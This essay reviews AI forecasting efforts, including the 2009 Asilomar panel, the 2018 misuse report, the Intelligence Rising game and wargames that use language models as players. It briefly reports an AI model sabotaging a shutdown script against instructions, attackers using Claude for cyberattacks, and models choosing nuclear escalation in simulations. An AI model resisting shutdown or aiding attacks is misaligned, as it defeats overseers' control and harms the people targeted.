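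They chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they admired the biologists for taking responsibility but saw much less urgency in AI. The biologists had faced a sudden new capability, whereas AI researchers openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing.

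One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with the fears, including the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of computers designs a more intelligent one. The members were sceptical of this and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was.

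Their reassurances look much weaker now. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests code, had simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AI has taken on much more of the industry's research since then. Also in May 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

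A sabotaged script in a test falls far short of a large-scale loss of control, and nobody has yet seen a runaway intelligence explosion. The panel's statement therefore hasn't failed outright, but it is almost impossible to score because the members gave neither a probability nor a date. "Unlikely" would have been a good forecast for the years up to 2020, but few AI researchers would now say with the same confidence that these outcomes are unlikely this century.

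The panel seems to have gone wrong by assuming that slow progress would continue. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the members saw no great urgency and found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including many leading AI researchers but none of the prominent outsiders whose fears they were assessing. The participants knew the limits of 2009's systems very well, but this gave them no special insight into what systems would be like in 2025.

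They did better on subjects that seemed less dramatic. The subgroup on ethics and law asked what would happen when machines appeared to care about people without having such feelings. In October 2025 California adopted a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The subgroup on shorter-term problems recommended work on machines that can explain their reasoning, and warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to build malware that learns about its victims. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had done this yet, and they wanted research on defences to start before anyone did.

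The panel also led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford programme that periodically reviews AI's effects on society. Horvitz (2014) traced the programme back to the panel in a paper of the same name, and as its founder he is a good source on where the idea came from. His plan for the programme included loss of control as a topic for study, five years after the panel had suggested reassuring the public about it. The panel's influence on researchers who had no personal connection to it is less clear.

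### Invented attacks and real ones

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was entirely about misuse, which had taken up one paragraph of the Asilomar report nine years earlier. Twenty-six people from universities, think tanks, a security company, OpenAI and elsewhere wrote it, building on a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and they wrote short fictional incidents to show what attacks on digital, physical and political security might look like.

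In a scenario about a digital attack, a woman who manages security robots opens a brochure about model trains. Software has used her online profile to make the brochure irresistible to her, and hidden code in it steals her password. The password goes to a server on the dark web, and the scenario ends with a prediction that someone will soon buy it and take over a robot. Personalised phishing by AI, as in the first half of this story, is now ordinary. In a 2024 experiment with 101 participants, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of people sent personalised emails that AI had researched and written by itself clicked on a link. Emails by human experts also got 54%, and generic ones got 12%.

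Attackers have since used AI for much more than bait. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2018 report, had helped to found Anthropic. The 2018 report had warned of more automated hacking, but none of its fictional incidents involved attackers tricking a general-purpose commercial assistant into helping them.

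In the physical scenario, a cleaning robot slips into a finance ministry among the ministry's own robots, cleans until it recognises the minister, then drives up to her and explodes. No assassination like this is known. The closest parallels involve drones and states at war. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, parked them near Russian airbases and launched them. Its security service said some drones relied on AI guidance after losing their signal. The scenario was right that attackers could hide a cheap machine close to a target, but a cleaning robot was a poor guess at which machine they would use.

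For political security, the authors imagined a man who is angry about his government's failures. He complains online and buys materials for a protest, and a police officer comes to his office because a computer system has flagged him as a threat. Governments have moved in this direction. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to find foreign students whose social media accounts appeared to support Hamas, and would revoke their visas. The authors also worried about AI propaganda, which has had limited effect so far.

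Brundage and his colleagues also made recommendations, which have aged better than the stories. They wanted AI researchers to consider possible misuse before publishing their work. They also suggested that a company could let customers use a model through a central service without handing over the model itself, so it could limit or cut off abusers. Most of the leading AI companies now sell their best models this way.

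The 2018 report probably contributed to the new publication norms, but nobody has shown that it caused them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the full version for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. In 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only through a central service. Clark was already working at OpenAI when he helped write the report, and Miles Brundage, its lead author, joined the company soon afterwards. Both then helped write OpenAI's paper on the release of GPT-2, and they might have argued for the same policy if the workshop had never taken place. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for its choice in 2020, since a central service let it charge for GPT-3.

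### Did the reports widen anyone's thinking?

Defenders of such work usually say that nobody meant it as prediction. Small Wars Journal's *Global Trends 2025* (2008) says this of the 2008 edition, whose purpose was to open readers' minds "to developments that might otherwise be missed". This is a fair defence of the scenarios, but readers can reasonably hold the analysts to the firmer statements around them. In 2012 the National Intelligence Council called predicting the future "an impossible feat", and a few pages later described its main trends as "virtually certain".

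Before the 2012 edition, the council commissioned an academic review of its four earlier reports. The reviewers found that the reports tended to underestimate how fast things change, and the analysts printed this criticism at the front of the new edition. Later in that edition, they wrote that robots and other new manufacturing technologies might bring a relatively slow transition. They were roughly right about factories but gave little attention to AI software, where progress sped up.

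Nobody appears to have measured readers' expectations before and after any of the three efforts, so the best available evidence on whether they widened people's thinking is timing. A report that widens thinking should raise an idea before its readers meet it everywhere else. Global Trends followed official interest in AI and did little to create it. Its first substantial treatment of AI came out in January 2017, ten months after a Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players and shortly after the White House had published two reports on AI.

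The reports also mentioned some dangers without thinking them through. In "Islands", a pandemic in 2023 cuts travel and slows trade, but the scenario doesn't develop it further. After Covid-19, the National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* acknowledged that earlier editions had imagined pandemics but "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive one could be. The 2017 edition gave existential risk from AI only one sentence, and none of its scenarios followed it up.

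Members of the Asilomar panel thought the public paid too much attention to radical outcomes such as loss of control, and wanted to redirect that attention to nearer problems. This was reasonable if they were right about the odds of those outcomes, but if they were wrong, successful outreach would have discouraged work on loss of control in years when few people were doing it.

Of these reports, the 2018 one is the most likely to have widened anyone's view. Security specialists already knew about phishing and drones, but many AI researchers were used to publishing everything and had little reason to think about criminals. OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 led them to argue publicly about whether publishing everything was safe. The report widened the range of harms its readers considered more than the range of AI systems. The attackers in its scenarios used better versions of the specialised tools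 of 2017, but ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, came out in November 2022, just inside the report's five-year horizon.

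## Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race

Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher who helped write the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, also wanted a way for people to act out the future of AI instead of reading about it. In July 2017 he took part in a three-person role-play in Oxford that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where he works. Avin and his collaborators developed the idea into Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies as AI grows more powerful. They have run it dozens of times under similar rules, so it is a good case for examining what repeated outcomes in an exercise mean.

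### From free role-play to fixed rules

The game had almost no rules from 2018 until the middle of 2019. Players chose their own roles, from presidents to campaigners, and could attempt anything, as Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. Facilitators asked players to be realistic but not too cautious, so that about one action in ten would be something they thought the real person had only a 10% chance of doing.

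In one of these games, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, most people content because of a universal basic income, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. Someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and insiders' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

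Free-form games covered a wide range of material, but they were hard to compare, and the results depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about the world. In late summer 2019 the designers spent five days in Oxford writing a structured version. Its four teams were the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese company Tencent. Some later games used Microsoft or Baidu instead. The designers revised the rules in 2020 and moved the game online during the pandemic. The core rules changed little after that.

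In this version, each team has a budget and hard (military), soft (influence) and cyber power. Teams climb a "technology tree", in which each advance unlocks the next. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The tree ends in "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

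*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, lists two ways to win. A team can develop radically transformative AI safely, or it can hold a three-point lead in its budget or one of its powers for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops radically transformative AI without enough safety work.

### One turn

A game has four to six turns, each representing two years and taking about half an hour. In each turn, the teams first negotiate. Each team then commits to two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its AI researchers to projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves everything at once, using judgement and six-sided dice, with a five or six counting as a success.

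In a hypothetical turn, Alphabet puts three of its five units of researchers on the next level of language technology and two on a product. It publicly opens a laboratory in Europe to attract more researchers, and secretly offers the US government early access to its models in return for light regulation. The US team publicly offers more visas to AI researchers and secretly improves its cyber defences. China publicly invests in chip factories and secretly tries to hack Alphabet. Tencent's players, who have sat with the Chinese government team since the first turn, recruit through the company's video games and publicly propose a joint safety project.

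The facilitator rolls one die for each unit of researchers, as in the 2019 rules. If a single success is enough, Alphabet's chance of reaching the next level of language technology is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70.$$

The dice show a two, a three and a five, so Alphabet succeeds. China's hack succeeds too, and the facilitator privately tells the Chinese team what it has stolen. She then announces to everyone that better language models have arrived and made automated propaganda easy, and that global stability has dropped from 7 to 6. The governments begin the next turn, set two years later, with a new problem and again two actions each.

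### How the facilitators found their patterns

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws lessons from 43 games, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. The lessons came from the memories of three co-authors, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox, who had helped design the game and facilitated it. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client.

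The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games to refresh their memory. The facilitators separately listed their answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines, and then worked together to sort the answers into twelve groups of patterns.

When research was public, companies almost always raced to advance as fast as they could. They spent a lot of time telling governments that safety mattered, but as the most powerful systems came within reach, they left safety until very late or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to wait, but no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns.

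Players agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games, and somebody usually defected. In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Chinese companies mostly acted as one with their government. American companies often worked with Washington too, but they wanted something in return and deceived their government more often than Chinese companies did.

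Most of these results are no more precise than "often" or "quite a few". Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't count how many games showed each pattern, which would have been hard because they had forms for only 40% of the games. They may also have better remembered dramatic endings and games that confirmed what they already thought. They acknowledge several of these weaknesses, including that their recollections were not independent because they had regularly shared their experiences with each other.

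### What a recurring pattern proves

Running a game many times reduces the influence of lucky dice and unusual players, but it doesn't correct for bias in the rules. If the real chance of a dangerous AI race were 50% and a game's rules raised it to 90%, the organisers could estimate the 90% figure after 43 games with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. After 430 games the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, but the estimate would still be about 40 points too high.

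The paper lists the rules connected with each pattern, and several of these rules could produce the pattern with little help from the players.

| Pattern | Feature of the design that favours it |
|---|---|
| Companies race | Developing radically transformative AI safely is a way to win, and teams must assign all their researchers every turn |
| Governments react late | They get two actions for every two years, and many problems appear only after a company has developed a technology |
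| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the US | US attempts must pass extra checks that represent Congress or the courts |
| Agreements break down | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it wants to defect |
| US policy is unstable | The US has an election every two turns, which a dice roll helps decide |

The games are not evidence for the third row's claim that complete nationalisation is harder in America, though the claim may well be true. The reasoning is close to circular, because facilitators already believed the claim, ruled accordingly, and then reported it.

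Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit part of this. They designed the game so that companies would "race ahead" unless governments acted early. They reply that governments had several chances to learn, because the same cycle of a new technology followed by new problems repeated during a game, and in most games the governments still couldn't keep up. They also point out that regulators were slow to deal with cars and social media. This is a reasonable defence of the assumption, but the evidence for it comes from history, not from the games.

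They also defend having so few teams on the grounds that adding actors that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it made little difference in the early free-form games. But facilitators decided what those actors' moves achieved, so this result too may reflect what the facilitators expected.

The first structured games, in 2019, are better evidence that the race doesn't come only from the victory conditions, because the designers hadn't yet formalised those conditions. Avin and colleagues noticed that in almost all of these games, players pursued more and more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. There were few games, though, and the designers had made researchers scarce to create tension between the teams.

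The refusal to delay deployment is more interesting, because the rules gave players a reason to delay. Players knew that unsafe deployment would make everyone lose, and many had backgrounds in which people worry about AI safety. But the decision usually came at the end of a game that had lasted about four hours. A player who waits on the last turn can't win, whereas a real company that waits can still compete the next year. Some groups did pause development earlier in the game, before reaching the most powerful systems, and the facilitators report that this frequently led to better outcomes. They also thought these pauses were perhaps less realistic, even though players had chosen them.

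The patterns may also have come from the players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made play more realistic. But many players had probably already read about AI races, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a president or chief executive would do.

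The findings about China are the hardest to trust. Facilitators report that China acted "relatively rationally and consistently" to reduce existential risk, and generally more responsibly than the United States. Over the years they became more accepting of the idea of China winning the race, as long as Western countries kept their autonomy. But most players came from Europe and the United States, and none of the in-person games took place in China. The authors say players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that it isn't clear whether confident portrayals were accurate.

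Green's experiments on role-play offer only limited support for Intelligence Rising, because his players just had to settle a specific dispute. The game's facilitators also have to judge how safe an untried technology is, and they did this in different ways.

The organisers could use games they have already run to distinguish between some of these explanations. In 2023 they introduced a version with a "policy tree", a menu of ways to govern advanced AI, but they left those games out of the study. If governments in those games still reacted late when offered good policies, the players' lack of ideas would be a less likely cause. The organisers also hope that other teams will build their own games so that people can compare the results. RAND and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have since run AI exercises. If games with different rules and facilitators kept producing races, that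 would be more informative than another game of Intelligence Rising.

### The patterns and the events of 2025 and 2026

The speed of technical progress in the game has held up well. Its designers set a faster pace than their own median estimates, partly for drama and partly so that world politics would still look familiar by the end. By 2024 they found, to their "chagrin", that this pace had been surprisingly accurate. They haven't published a list of dated claims with scores, so outsiders can't check how accurate it was.

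The designers did worse at predicting which companies would lead. The companies in the game were established giants, and start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks, but by 2024 the designers acknowledged that small start-ups were building the most innovative systems. They also had not specifically foreseen ChatGPT. They have since changed which companies the teams play. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* gave OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples.

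The games in the study ended in July 2024, so later events provide a fairer test. In these games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to disrupt earlier agreements and strategies. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day. In March, Gruetzemacher told Axios that the course of the race depended heavily on who governed in Washington, and that current events were confirming this. He was right about the direction, but the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order in July 2024, so anyone following the campaign could have predicted the revocation.

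The White House also adopted the language of a race when it called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. This is consistent with the games, but the title may also reflect years of people in Washington describing AI as a race, and the designers had built their game around the same idea.

Cutting off the supply of chips also tended to slow AI in the games without stopping it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, despite US limits on chip exports. But the limits dated from 2022, when fewer than half of the 43 games were still to come, so players in those later games could already see a contest over chips taking shape.

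The tension between companies and states over weapons in the games matches real events more closely. In the games, the US government often asked technology companies to build autonomous weapons. Some agreed in exchange for resources and others refused. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The games had included a similar dispute before this happened, although there was already a precedent in 2018, when Google employees protested against military AI work.

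On safety, real companies have sometimes been more cautious than the players. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. This doesn't directly contradict the game, because the players who refused to wait were deciding about far more powerful systems on the last turn. But it shows that a company can hold back a model and stay in the race, which is hard to represent in a game that ends after four hours.

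The most alarming patterns in the games remain untested. In about a third of the most recent games in the study, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. These events mostly happened late in the game, when a rival was close to radically transformative AI.

### Who has played and what came of it

The 43 groups included four from AI companies, two from insurance companies and seven from think tanks or other non-profit organisations. Most of the rest were students, academics and people on training courses. The study lists no government client, though it describes three clients only as "other". Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, does include government AI policy and foresight teams among its clients in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). Assuming an average of eight players a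 game, the charity estimates that about 150 people from 11 clients played between November 2022 and April 2024. Over those 18 months it raised £222,940 in donations and earned £8,745 from its activities, so most of its income came from donors rather than paying clients.

No evaluation of what players learned appears to have been published, although the organisers have repeatedly promised one. CSER describes surveys before and after the game, observation during play and assessments by the facilitator, and says that academic papers will appear "shortly". In 2024 the charity was preparing a paper on whether the game changed players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues said a separate study using surveys and interviews was under way. None of the three mentions a comparison group.

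Until that work appears, the only evidence on learning is facilitators' impressions, which the paper labels as such. Facilitators saw players make large changes in their beliefs, become less sure of their forecasts and take cybersecurity more seriously. These effects are plausible in a game where players lose secrets to hackers. But a facilitator who hears players say such things straight after a game can't tell whether the changes last or whether the new beliefs are more accurate.

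The best-documented later use is a documentary, also called *Intelligence Rising*, which came out in 2026. The charity pledged up to £200,000 towards it and helped to design and adjudicate a series of wargames connected with it. The British Council's *Intelligence Rising*, a catalogue entry for the film, credits the wargame in it to Marc Warner, an AI entrepreneur, so that game may differ considerably from the one in the 43-game study. The participants included the retired American general Stanley McChrystal and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to SXSW London's *Intelligence Rising*, a festival listing. The film-makers are raising money to run wargames for governments, according to Creative Visions' *Intelligence Rising*, but this is not yet evidence of use.

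No published document connects a finding from the game to a particular law, budget or company policy. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that he wanted to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. One player wrote up a variant for 8 to 20 people, *agi development role playing game*, which adds a team representing AI safety researchers.

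## Military wargames with autonomous systems and AI players

Military wargames tend to cover narrower questions about AI than Intelligence Rising does, such as whether a clash between robot ships would escalate more easily than one between crewed ships. Researchers have also started to use language models as players. Organisers can seldom bring experienced officers together more than a few times, but they can run the same crisis with language models hundreds of times.

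### RAND's game with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and seven colleagues, draws on a wargame in which the players' forces included AI and autonomous systems. It examines how such forces would affect deterrence (dissuading an opponent from taking some action) in a conflict fought without nuclear weapons.

In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. In a hypothetical case, two navies patrol the same strait with robot ships set to return fire without human approval. A sensor on one ship misidentifies a flare as a missile, and the ship fires. Three ships on the other side fire back within seconds. Ships have sunk before either admiral hears about the flare, and each government believes the other attacked first.

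Players also chose different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. A commander who lets machines fire on their own gives up the chance to hesitate, which makes a threat more believable. But an opponent can't see a software setting in satellite photos, as it can see tanks at a border. The RAND team expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. A player who hands control to the machines to look determined may therefore remove the person most likely to notice that the opponent is backing off.

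The other two findings are that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look to others like a weaker security commitment.

One wargame can show that an outcome is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how common that outcome is. If accidental escalation occurred in only 5% of such conflicts, one game in twenty would still produce it. The finding about speed is weaker still, because no player can behave like a future autonomous weapon, so someone has to decide in advance how fast it reacts and what it mistakes for an attack. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), a second RAND project from that year, also depended on such decisions. It adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat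 vehicles, which required modifying the game's combat statistics.

Wong and her colleagues called their report exploratory and recommended wargaming more scenarios. Their conclusions about speed are best read as a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism.

### What officers do when a drone is shot down

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, designed the games in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) to isolate a single cause. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior American commander after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was identical. The teams had no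 opponent, which makes the games closer to tabletop exercises than to wargames but also meant that nobody had to judge what the teams' moves achieved.

| What the team did or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
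| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

Players who had lost a drone made jokes. An army officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and the officer's team agreed that it would not go to war over a Predator. The players still worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

Seven games sounds like very few, and Lin-Greenberg says that samples of this size prevent statistical inference. But random assignment makes them more informative than they look. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were always going to recommend strikes. The chance that all three would happen to land in the crewed group is

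$$\frac{1}{\binom{7}{3}} = \frac{1}{35} \approx 0.03.$$

The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to luck. The games can't show whether a president would react as these officers did, or whether the crew's deaths mattered more than their presence. Lin-Greenberg addressed the second question by surveying 158 US military officers and varying whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. Even when the pilot survived, officers wanted a stronger response than they did for a drone.

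Real incidents also suggest that shooting down a drone provokes a milder response than shooting down a crewed aircraft, though the evidence is less clear. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have been angrier partly because the jet was the second aircraft it had lost to Turkey within weeks. In June 2019 Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk drone worth $130 million, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". He also wrote that he had called off a planned strike ten minutes before it was due. American commanders had therefore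 prepared an option that none of Lin-Greenberg's four drone teams recommended, and the response stayed small because Trump cancelled it.

These results fit RAND's suggestion that crewed systems deter better, since an attacker has more to fear from killing a crew. But in another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft, so drones may lead to more shootdowns but milder responses to each. None of this tests RAND's finding about speed, because people fly Predators by remote control and Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to talk, which the admirals in the strait lacked. Slower machines could cause trouble too, because, as a Sasakawa Peace Foundation essay points out, if a machine can't explain its decision, the people in charge can still only follow it.

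Randomised games about AI itself are also feasible with senior players. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Washington think tank CSIS describes crisis simulations it ran in early 2023 for people with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI.

### Language models as players and referees

In a game between language models, a program gives each model a description of its country and of events so far, and the model picks an action from a menu or writes its own. A separate model acts as referee and describes the consequences, which the program adds to the history before starting the next turn. Games with a fixed list of moves have long been possible to automate. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system that automates games in which players say in their own words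 what they want to do.

Armed forces are already trying AI in wargames. During the 2026 academic year, a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up rulings in an exercise for a course on China, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. Earlier versions with strict rules had produced mixed results. Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that US Marines and other service members were due to play against an AI-controlled adversary with drone swarms and carrier groups.

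*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 107 people in all, with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Each team could choose among 21 actions over two moves. The models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

The details are more troubling than the overall score. Results depended on which model played and on whether the researchers asked it to write out the team's discussion or just state the team's decision. That choice changed how aggressive the team was and how many actions it took. In the written discussions, the imaginary team members barely interacted. Telling the model about players' backgrounds and preferences did not make it behave like them.

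Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may write better arguments. But the missing interaction matters, because groups don't just average their members' views. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, then changed their minds less after getting new information. A model that writes one sensible answer for five officers could miss both effects.

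### Why do the models escalate?

In early games between AI models, all five that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested showed some form of escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict and sometimes ended in nuclear war, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The worst of the five was the only one not trained with human feedback. Better models also escalated. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, described games in which leading models ran two fictional nuclear powers. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations, and in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) he called the results "sobering".

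Seven months later, the wargamers League and Dawson (2026) tried to get a similar result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put models in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The countries avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When they then gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models launched nuclear weapons.

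League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had blamed the training text, which contains more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about backing down. Both explanations can be true, since a model may have learned from that text how a country acts when told to win. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version can't settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because Payne's models chose from a menu and had specified goals.

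Other researchers have changed one thing at a time. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a country called Alpha in a contest over a resource. The first nine rounds are a fixed history in which the situation worsens, and the model decides only the tenth, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain the model's choice. Only the language of the prompt varies, and the paper's subtitle advises anyone who doesn't want a strike to "try asking it in Japanese". No theory of deterrence predicts that the language of the prompt would matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) makes the general point that an answer reflecting a stable tendency should not change with the way someone asks the question.

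### The argument against using the results

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl, 2026) argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, which outsiders can check, that the system is safe for that use. It lists five ways such games can fail: decision laundering, opaque adjudication, role collapse, escalation caused by the referee's rulings, and a lack of strategic imagination.

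An invented case illustrates all five. A defence ministry runs a thousand automated games about a blockade. A minister who already favours sending warships launders that decision by presenting it as the result of the games. Nobody can explain why the model acting as referee ruled that the blockading fleet would open fire, so the adjudication is opaque. The role of the hostile president collapses as the answers from the model playing him gradually come to resemble those of a cautious Western analyst. In some games both players try to calm things down, but the referee rules that a nervous captain has sunk a ferry, so the escalation comes from the ruling. No player in any of the games tries anything that strategists have not already written about.

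Human wargames share several of these faults. The UK Ministry of Defence has warned that adjudicators can become the dominant player, and people have used human games to justify decisions too. But players in a human game can dispute a ruling and demand reasons from the adjudicator. If one model plays both sides and also referees, there may be nobody in the game to notice that a ruling is strange. A thousand model runs also look more scientific than an afternoon with twelve officers, which makes them easier to use to justify a decision.

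Matlin and Riedl would still use the games to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games played only by models as wargaming.

### What a thousand runs can measure

Supporters of AI players mostly point to scale. Planners can run many more simulations than with people alone, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes, and can change one condition while keeping the rest fixed. League and Dawson argue that even a well-funded human game could never include enough runs to account for players' backgrounds, their moods and the referees' biases. Separating the two differences between their game and Payne's, for example, would take four versions, and running each 50 times with four people on each side would require 1,600 places for human players. CSIS adds in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using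 Generative AI* that traditional games are costly and opaque, and that cheaper ones would let academics and ordinary citizens take part.

Repetition does remove chance from the result, but runs of the same model are not independent evidence. Statisticians describe the problem with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from which model is playing. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a thousand runs of one model tell us about as much about models in general as ten runs by ten different models would. A million runs would be no better. Spreading the thousand runs evenly over ten models raises the figure to about 92.

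AI players may behave differently from the presidents and generals they stand in for. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), most studies that compare simulated people with real ones find less variety among the simulated ones, and critics say that models drift towards an "average persona". This is a serious defect in a crisis game, where an unusual leader may matter more than a typical one. After a NATO wargame about the Arctic with an AI adversary, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reported that the AI could make a state look too rational and underplay its leader's psychology and its political volatility. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that copied human decisions well would capture how weird people are.

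When a wargame is meant to study human leaders, running it many times with an AI model mainly gives a precise measurement of the model's habits. Lin-Greenberg's seven games are better evidence about officers than Payne's 95% figure is about heads of government. But a commander who will be advised by an AI system needs to know that system's habits, and hundreds of runs are an excellent way to find them. The test would have to use the same model, instructions and objectives as the real adviser, because in League and Dawson's game, adding one objective was enough to turn a negotiated way out into a nuclear exchange.

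## What 2026 Looks Like, a five-year scenario written in 2021

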